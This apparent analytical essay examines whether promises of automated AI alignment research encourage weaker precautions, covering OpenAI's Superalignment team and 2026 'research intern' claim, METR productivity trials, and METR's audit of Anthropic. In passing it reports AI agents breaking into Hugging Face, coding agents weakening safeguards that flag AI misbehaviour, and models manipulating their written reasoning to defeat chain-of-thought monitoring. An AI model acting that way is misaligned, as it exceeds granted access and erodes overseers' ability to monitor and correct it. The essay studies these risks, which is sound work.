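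Bloomberg's *The scientists who popularized carbon capture have a warning about it* (2025) reports that most countries with net-zero goals in their emissions plans rely on carbon removal. About 60 countries had updated their plans since agreeing to move away from fossil fuels, and none had set a target for producing less oil and gas. Obersteiner told Bloomberg that future removal "should never be used as an excuse to delay emission reductions". The lack of targets could be a sign that the promise of removal deters countries from cutting emissions, but it could also have the simpler explanation that oil is profitable.

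Many researchers who work on carbon removal share the worry that it could discourage efforts to cut emissions, according to a survey described in *Carbon removal experts* (Hiar, 2024). Their opinion deserves weight because they have some reason to play down the risk, but it is still an opinion. In a controlled game about sunlight-reflecting technology, however, players who had the option of using it invested more in cutting emissions, perhaps because the option made the danger feel more real. But players don't face pressure from voters or an oil industry, so the game is weak evidence of what a finance ministry would do.

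The evidence supports only the conclusion that counting on carbon removal made weaker emissions cuts look compatible with strict targets, and that governments then made weak cuts. Nobody knows how much stronger the cuts would otherwise have been.

### Could automated alignment have the same effect?

A developer that expects AI to solve alignment may hire fewer human alignment researchers, accept thinner evidence that its next model is safe, or see less reason to slow down. Pachocki came close to this argument when he warned against "an excuse for recklessness". Obersteiner used the same word about the carbon removal technology he had helped invent.

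OpenAI and Anthropic already use promised safety benefits to support present decisions, but there is much weaker evidence that this led either company to take fewer precautions. Anthropic loosened its commitments in February 2026, but it said this was because it could not follow the stricter rules alone. Amodei's call for a slower pace also shows that people can believe in those benefits without becoming less careful.

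Developers could make the question easier to answer if, like Grant and colleagues, they compared two plans. They would write down how fast they would build, and with what safeguards, if they knew that automated alignment research would fail. The difference between that plan and their real one is the precaution that the promise has replaced.

The comparison with carbon removal is in some ways too harsh on AI. Carbon capture and storage (CCS) spread slowly partly because few customers would pay to bury a waste gas. Developers also have commercial reasons to want automated researchers, so they will probably build them, and the slow growth of CCS is a poor guide to how soon. It is unclear whether these systems will do sound safety work. Governments that distrusted carbon removal also had a well-understood alternative in burning less coal, oil and gas. AI developers can slow down, but nobody knows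 whether human researchers would solve alignment in the extra time.

In other ways, the comparison with carbon removal understates the risk of relying on promised safety benefits. Building a removal plant adds little to the danger it is meant to reduce, whereas an automated alignment researcher capable enough to help may itself be dangerous. Carbon removal is also measured in tonnes, so anyone can add up how much a plan assumes and compare it with what exists. Alignment has no such unit, so a developer could rely heavily on the promise without anyone, including the developer, knowing how heavily. Finally, a world that overshoots its temperature target may be able to bring the temperature back down, although doing so would be very expensive and some damage would last. If a badly aligned system took control away from people, they might have no chance to apply the remedy later.

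## OpenAI's promises of an automated researcher, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI planned to build an AI that would do alignment research and to use it to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. It disbanded the team in charge after ten months. In October 2025, it announced two broader targets, an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said it met the intern target on schedule.

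### Superalignment

In 2023 developers aligned their models largely by having people rate the answers, which works only if the people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI accepted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that this would fail for systems much smarter than the raters. It planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable successors step by step. A new team would train this researcher with feedback from people assisted by AI, then search its behaviour and inner workings for problems. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

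Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, explained the plan that month in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He wanted AI to take over 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks in alignment research. He aimed so high because the work left to people limits how fast the research can go. If AI does a share p of the work almost instantly, measured by the hours it would take people, they still have to do the remaining 1 − p, so the research goes 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as fast. Automating half the work only doubles the speed, while automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast and 99 percent a hundred times. Most of the promised gain therefore comes from the last few percent, which are probably the tasks people find hardest to hand over.

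Leike also divided the tasks into ordinary machine-learning engineering and alignment research. The engineering includes writing the code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results. He expected the industry to automate this whatever his team did. The alignment research includes deciding which experiment would improve scalable oversight, or what to do next after finishing a paper. He saw automating this research as his team's real job, because alignment was "still so vague and confusing" that experts disagreed about the most promising directions.

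Filan pressed Leike on whether an AI clever enough to do this would already be dangerous. Leike called that an empirical question. He proposed measuring how good a model is at, say, copying itself out of the company's computers, and comparing that with how useful it is for alignment research. He thought the more critical problem was distinguishing a model that honestly tries to help from one that only pretends to.

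OpenAI did say who would judge whether it had solved the problem. It wrote in a footnote that solving it includes producing evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community". This standard is demanding and leaves the judgment to people outside the company, but it would be hard to tell when a community that disagrees this much had been convinced.

### What happened to a fifth of the computing power

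With the plan, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The newsletter *AISN 14* called the team the largest single commitment by any leading AI laboratory or government. But people were already reading the pledge in different ways. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", which made the pledge sound like a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would acquire over the four years. That would have been a much bigger promise, because OpenAI's computing power was growing fast.

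Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that share. Six people familiar with its work told him that its regular quarterly budgets were far smaller, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One of them said the team never learned how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent.

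Kahn's sources were anonymous and may have been biased because they had lost a fight over the budget. But their accounts agreed on the main point with one another and with what Leike wrote under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The 1 to 2 percent may also be a share of a larger total than the one in the pledge. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled since July 2023, 2 percent of the new total would be 6 percent of the old one, still far below the 20 percent pledged.

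The pledge's wording offers OpenAI a better defence. OpenAI dedicated the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", not to the team, and expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. If the pledge allows most of the computing power to be used in the fourth year, OpenAI could still keep it by July 2027. An outsider with full access to OpenAI's records might therefore still be unable to say whether it broke the pledge, because nobody had specified which computing use to count or when to count it.

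OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. Sutskever had voted the previous November to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and had not returned to work after the staff revolted and Altman came back. OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote publicly that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the remaining staff that it was moving them to other jobs. According to Kahn's sources, nobody else on the team had enough standing to secure computing power for it after Sutskever left. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep improving to match each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing existing models.

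The team did publish some research. In its best-known paper, from December 2023, the team tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic later gave the same question to its own agents. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The four-year term ends in July 2027, but OpenAI closed the team long before then. Nobody gave the plan a proper try, so the episode is weak evidence about whether it was feasible. It is better evidence about whether a company will put the planned resources into alignment when its products need the same chips. This matters a great deal for automated research, because the amount of work automated researchers can do depends on how many chips they have. Leike had told Filan that the beauty of recruiting AI was that "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", meaning the processors AI runs on,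 but someone still has to assign those GPUs to alignment.

### From an "intern-level" assistant to a definition

OpenAI's next dated promise was about AI research in general. In a livestream in October 2025, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research* records that OpenAI said of both dates in the livestream that "we may be completely wrong about them". Altman added on X that "we may totally fail at this goal".

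"Intern-level" is hard to test because interns' abilities and duties vary widely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closest to offering a test. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he wanted to prove that the intern could handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments. By March 2026, the description had changed to an intern that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*).

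On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". By its definition, an intern "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

That definition does not include proposing follow-on experiments. If the tasks are well defined, someone else has already decided what to try, and deciding what to try is the kind of work Leike had thought most important to automate for alignment. In OpenAI's defense, the October wording is a journalist's paraphrase of Pachocki, who may have meant it loosely. The standard of "a few days" was also public six months before the deadline, so OpenAI did not invent it in September to fit its results.

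Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, "took the measurements, and published the grade." OpenAI knows its own agents better than anyone and could still have graded them correctly, but its definition left a lot open to interpretation. The definition has no pass mark, so "can carry out" could mean nine times in ten or one time in five. It also doesn't limit how much direction a person may give. Two honest people could therefore look at the same agents in September 2026 and disagree about whether OpenAI had an intern.

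The published figures also don't cover the tasks of a few days that the definition mentions. The September post gives a figure for human help on tasks of four to eight hours. When OpenAI updated its measurements in November, agents were finishing about a third of tasks of that length without help. Agents may well do some of the longer tasks too, especially with a person steering, but these rates don't establish it.

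### Inputs, activity and results

OpenAI's evidence includes money spent, hours run, experiments started and tasks completed, but only some of it is relevant to whether research improved. The table compares the September figures with those from the November update, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

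| Kind of evidence | Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Agent use per day by the median researcher, at list prices | More than $600 (August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Input | The same for a researcher at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 (August) | $23,000 (October) |
| Activity | Agent running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday (August) | 5.7 per researcher per day (November update) |
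| Result | Tasks of 2 to 4 hours that agents finished without help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Result | Tasks of 4 to 8 hours that agents finished without help | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

Spending data show that researchers use the agents a lot. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson calculated that rate from OpenAI's data. But some of the rise may come from researchers switching to more expensive models, as OpenAI pointed out. Heavy use is also a poor guide to benefit, as the spread of computer-aided detection through American clinics showed. OpenAI's researchers still seem to value their agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

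OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents ran, not how much they produced, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as "more than three days of research output" for every day a human works. An agent that spends all night failing to fix a bug adds more to this figure than one that fixes it in ten minutes. At eight hours per workday, 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours. Having roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher is a big change in how a laboratory works, but it is not equivalent to giving each researcher three extra colleagues.

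The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI cautioned that its computing power had grown, which would let people run more experiments with or without agents. In the November update, OpenAI sorted its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and put experiments and lines of changed code under outputs. They are better described as measures of activity, because a pointless experiment counts as much as one that changes a model.

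The success rates are the best published evidence, since they at least measure whether tasks got done. For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes, left out those the classifier was unsure of, and found that success had generally risen since January. It also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. This isn't damning, since supervisors step in with human interns too, but it means the agents' success is partly due to the people steering them. The rate also doesn't show whether a person spent ten seconds fixing a typing error or an hour rescuing the project.

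The November figures count only tasks without human help, which removes that problem, but OpenAI acknowledged that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents finish 60 percent of the three-hour tasks that suit them and 10 percent of those that don't. In March researchers hand over 30 suitable tasks and 70 unsuitable ones, and agents finish 25 of the 100. By October the researchers have learned what works and hand over 70 suitable tasks and 30 unsuitable ones. Agents now finish 45 of the 100, although they have not improved. OpenAI's agents surely did improve in 2026, since the company kept replacing its models with stronger ones, but the rise from 23 to 46 percent doesn't show by how much.

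Success also varied by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, which made up a minimal share of what agents wrote as of August.

Staff interviews suggest that this may be changing. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor research judgement, and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. If that holds up, it is better evidence of a contribution to research than a count of agent-workdays, though the contribution is to making models more capable.

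OpenAI deserves credit for publishing figures that weaken its own headline, including how often people had to step in. It described its methods, called its measurements preliminary, and warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than the individual metrics. It also wants the law to require it and its competitors to publish such data. OpenAI's disclosure compares well with the secrecy around Tesla's Autosteer figures but falls short of Waymo's public crash data. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun its classifier on the same tasks to check its verdicts.

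### What the figures show about alignment research

Almost none of this evidence bears on the safety promise that an automated researcher could also do alignment research. The success rates and agent-workdays cover a whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

One figure in the November update does concern alignment. OpenAI's tally of contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77 percent from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI linked the increase to new hires, to staff moving into safety work, and to the aftermath of the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The increase is good news, but it measures effort and doesn't show that agents made any of these people faster or that their work found anything.

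The success rates could also mislead anyone who applied them to alignment research. OpenAI could calculate them only for tasks whose outcome its classifier could establish. Much of alignment research consists of hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors. Those tasks are the most likely to be missing from the sample, so a success rate of 46 percent, or even 95 percent, on the other tasks would be little evidence of the rate on them.

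Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will favour capabilities research, partly because coding and mathematics have tests that a program can score, so developers can train models directly on success. On one well-known coding benchmark, the best systems' scores rose from about 20 percent to over 85 percent in two years. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a model is honest or will accept correction. Alignment also involves conceptual questions that an engineer trying to improve a benchmark score never has to answer, such as what it means for a system to be aligned.

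AI research creates a lot of checking work, even where checking is easy. OpenAI released a set of AI-written mathematical results in October 2026 and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A flawed argument that a model is safe may be harder to reject than a proof with a wrong sign, because it may have no single line that everyone agrees is wrong.

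In 2023, Leike answered the worry about capabilities by telling Filan that the alignment community is much smaller, so alignment gains more if automation benefits both fields equally. Whether this is right depends on what "equally" means. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. If each field gets 1,000 AI researchers as good as the human ones, alignment grows 21-fold and capabilities only double. If every person instead gets ten AI assistants, both fields grow 11-fold and the ratio between them stays the same. Leike's argument holds only under the first arrangement, in which a company deliberately gives a small field a large share of its computing power. The Superalignment team's experience is not encouraging on that point. OpenAI's figures per researcher look more like the second arrangement, although the company may well divide its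 agents unevenly between teams.

One of OpenAI's main tools for checking alignment became less reliable as the intern improved. In the livestream of October 2025, OpenAI presented the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, as a promising but "somewhat fragile" way to study what a model really values. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI declared the intern goal met, Pachocki wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Newer models can manipulate their written reasoning, and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, which makes it harder to trust such agents with alignment research.

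In the September post, OpenAI admitted that it had not worked out how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), that it could not assume alignment would keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. These admissions deserve more weight than the milestone because they go against the company's interest in looking ready. By September 2026, the feasibility claim had partly come true for AI research in general, but OpenAI had published no result showing the same for alignment.

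### What would count in March 2028

Descriptions of the March 2028 target vary. Pachocki spoke of a "system capable of autonomously delivering" on larger research projects, according to ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean original research from start to finish. Heaven describes many agents working together as "a whole research lab in a data center". Kahn expects a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI's September post describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" on alignment as well as deep learning.

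These descriptions refer to quite different systems. A system that completes a project after a person has chosen the question would more or less satisfy Harvey's description, but not Kahn's. "Under human supervision" could mean anything from approving each experiment to reading a monthly summary. If OpenAI waits until 2028 to choose a description, it will probably be able to find one that fits whatever it has built.

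OpenAI still has 15 months to settle the terms. A fair test would use projects that take a skilled team months, and OpenAI would set in advance how many the system has to complete and how much help it may have. Outside researchers would judge the results, preferably without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them. The system would also have to choose some of the questions itself, which separates a researcher from the intern OpenAI defined in September. A good share of the projects would have to be in alignment, because otherwise OpenAI could pass the test without making progress on its safety promise.

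The two sets of dates don't fit together well either. Under the 2023 plan, a roughly human-level alignment researcher would help solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence by July 2027. OpenAI's present timetable has the automated researcher arriving in 2028, eight months after that deadline. A less capable system might be enough to meet the 2023 goal, though, and OpenAI may build the automated researcher early.

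## Measuring whether AI speeds up research

A speed-up is how many times faster people work with AI than they would without it. It can't be calculated from OpenAI's figures on agent use, because they include no comparable work done without agents. The most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for, then compare how long the two sets of tasks take.

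### The trials of 2025

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran a trial of this kind between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The tools in that trial are long out of date, and part of the slowdown probably came from developers who had little practice with them. The more useful finding today is that the developers got the direction of the effect wrong, even though they knew their projects well and had just done the tasks.

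METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, developers from the first trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

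Both of the later estimates are compatible with no effect. But METR does not trust them, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would make them do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another never finished any of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

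This can hide a large benefit. Suppose AI makes no difference to half of a developer's tasks and cuts the other half from 20 hours to two. If the developer submits only tasks from the first half, the trial will show no time saved. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it can't say by how much. The Swedish mammography trial avoided this problem because women came for screening whether or not software would help read their images.

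METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The work became harder to time because developers often did something else while an agent was running.

METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from choosing their tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder. As the tools improve, people lose more by working without them. Good trials are therefore likely to get more expensive at the same time as companies and governments need them most.

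### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys are a much cheaper way to measure this. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

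How much AI speeds up a researcher's work can differ from how much it increases the value of what she produces, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher without AI spends a 40-hour week on the analyses her project needs most. With AI, she finishes them in 20 hours and spends the other 20 building interactive charts that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Her week's output would have taken 140 hours without AI, so she has worked 3.5 times as fast. But if the charts are worth a tenth as much to the project as the analyses, she has produced only 1.1 times as much value.

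METR tried to measure value by asking respondents, for example, how many copies of themselves without AI an employer would have to hire to replace them. Value is closer to what matters for research progress, but people find it harder to estimate. METR recommends that companies also ask managers such questions, because they may judge the value of the work more soberly than the person who did it.

METR's employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the survey. They may have remembered the first trial and lowered their estimates accordingly. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff were closer to the truth, which would mean that most other respondents overestimated.

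Other signs also point to overestimation. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025, although METR's trial from that spring, which covered different people and measured time, found a slowdown. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

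The median respondent would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This suggests that people sincerely believe AI helps them, as OpenAI's staff did when they offered to give up colleagues for it. But participants in the first trial also sincerely believed that AI helped them, and they were mistaken.

### Why the slowest part sets the pace

Even an accurate figure for coding would not give the speed-up for research as a whole, because the work that AI leaves to people sets a limit. Jan Leike's calculation for alignment research assumed that AI does its share almost instantly. If AI instead makes a share p of the work s times as fast, that part takes p/s of the project's original time and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole project goes faster by a factor of

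speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding is half the work and AI makes it eight times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If AI did the coding instantly, the project would still take half the original time, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2 times.

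| Share of the work that AI accelerates | Twice as fast | Eight times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 20 |

If AI does half of the research work eight times as fast, making it even faster adds little to the overall speed-up, but extending it to 80 percent of the work at the same speed nearly doubles the speed-up. Anyone measuring the pace of research should therefore look at what people still do unaided and what they still have to wait for, such as a long training run.

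The formula assumes that people carry on doing the same project in the same way, but researchers write more code when it takes less effort. Some of the extra code may replace slower kinds of work, as when a researcher tests ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. METR's *Notes* summarise an argument by its researcher Thomas Kwa that, given this increase, coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve. That seems to conflict with Kwa's assumption that coding had been about half the job, because speeding up half a job can at most double output.

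The limit applies if a project needs a fixed amount of code. In that case, nobody would have a reason to write more than twice as much code, because the other half of the work could not keep up with it. Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much. Either the extra code was worth something or they were wasting a lot of effort. Kwa assumed that it was worth something, though each further line was worth less than the last, and used a standard model from economics:

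research output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

The exponent of 0.5 comes from the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this estimate hardly changed when he varied how easily code can replace other work. The estimate could be too low, because the model includes only AI's help with code.

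The weak point is the assumption that eight times as many lines means eight times as much code like that written before AI. AI may use more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, a comparison of ten developers suggested that they added about 1.8 times as many lines when they had AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing 8 by 1.8 gives 4.4 times as much code, and the square root of that gives a speed-up of 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues thought that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of the remaining code might be of very little use. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and a speed-up of only 1.6.

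People may also write more code because agents have made it more fun, or because managers can count it. Kwa acknowledged these problems, settled on a central estimate of about 2.5, and noted that others at METR disagreed. The calculation shows which assumptions would make the speed-up small, but it is a poor way to choose between 1.6 and 2.8, because the answer depends on how much of the code is useful, which only Anthropic can check.

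Speeding up researchers also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, since progress depends on computing power too. To allow for this, Ryan Greenblatt has suggested raising the researchers' speed-up to the power of 0.55. By that rule, if researchers work 2.8 times as fast, the company's progress is about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast.

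### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly researchers' models improve, rather than measuring the researchers themselves. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. The team did not try any unreleased models and had not asked to.

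Anthropic combines its models' results on many benchmarks into one score, using its own version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed. METR compared how fast the scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8) |
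| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The margin of error in the main analysis is misleadingly narrow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the margin covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index like this has no natural unit, so METR also had to assume a distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions gave results as low as 1.1, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

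The lower figure for all developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

Unreleased models strengthened the case that the pace of improvement had really changed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the rise in public models' scores alone could look like a single jump. With the newer internal models included, scores kept rising quickly after the jump. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

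METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors may have contributed, particularly in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one researcher there thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

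It is easy to confuse how much faster research is than it was in the past with how much faster it is than it would be without AI. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, then without AI its pace would now be about 1.2 times the old one. The speed-up from AI would be 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times.

AI was mostly helping people do research rather than replacing them. One researcher said staff used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. METR reported that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

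In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but they don't strictly contradict its estimate. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of 2. The staff could be right about their own work even if the company still has to wait for training runs or better ideas.

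### Checking a company with the company's own data

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

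The reason is serious, because publishing the details could make the world less safe if they would help competitors build dangerous systems sooner. But the details are also commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have wanted to keep them secret anyway, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, as they had to rely on the American road-safety regulator's when it reported that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by 40 percent. METR was much more open about this weakness than the regulator was. It published its range of estimates, marked where redactions affected its conclusions, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies for criticising redactions. But outsiders can't redo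 METR's analysis, whereas a small statistics firm eventually found the errors in the Tesla figure by redoing the regulator's.

METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence, because it was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

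The next disagreement was about how to describe the speed-up. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is consistent with the public wording, but METR suggested that calling the figure about two would have been more informative than calling it below two.

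The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but the wording matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A reader of the public report could have thought that Anthropic was still some way from the threshold.

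METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had passed the line for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

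The episode is a good argument for outside audits, even heavily redacted ones. Without METR, the public would have had only the statement "not yet by a factor of 2". It also shows how much an audit depends on the company, which decided what METR could see and how much of that readers could see afterwards.

### Progress on what?

METR's estimate is for capability on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable answer. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which sounds much broader. METR is uncertain how its benchmark figures relate to wider usefulness. In another METR study, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

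That gap does not necessarily invalidate a comparison of speeds. If the maintainers would have rejected half of the passing work in both 2024 and 2026, a rise in the scores would still reflect a real improvement. The comparison becomes misleading if the gap grows, for example because developers increasingly train on tasks that a program can score. Models are also solving more of the tasks in Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves fewer on which a better model could score higher.

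None of these measurements is about safety research. METR timed work on open-source software in its trials, surveyed people about technical work in general, and assessed how capable Anthropic's models were. There does not seem to be a comparable estimate of how much AI has accelerated alignment research, at Anthropic or elsewhere. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it was unclear whether AI raises productivity as much in safety teams as in other teams.

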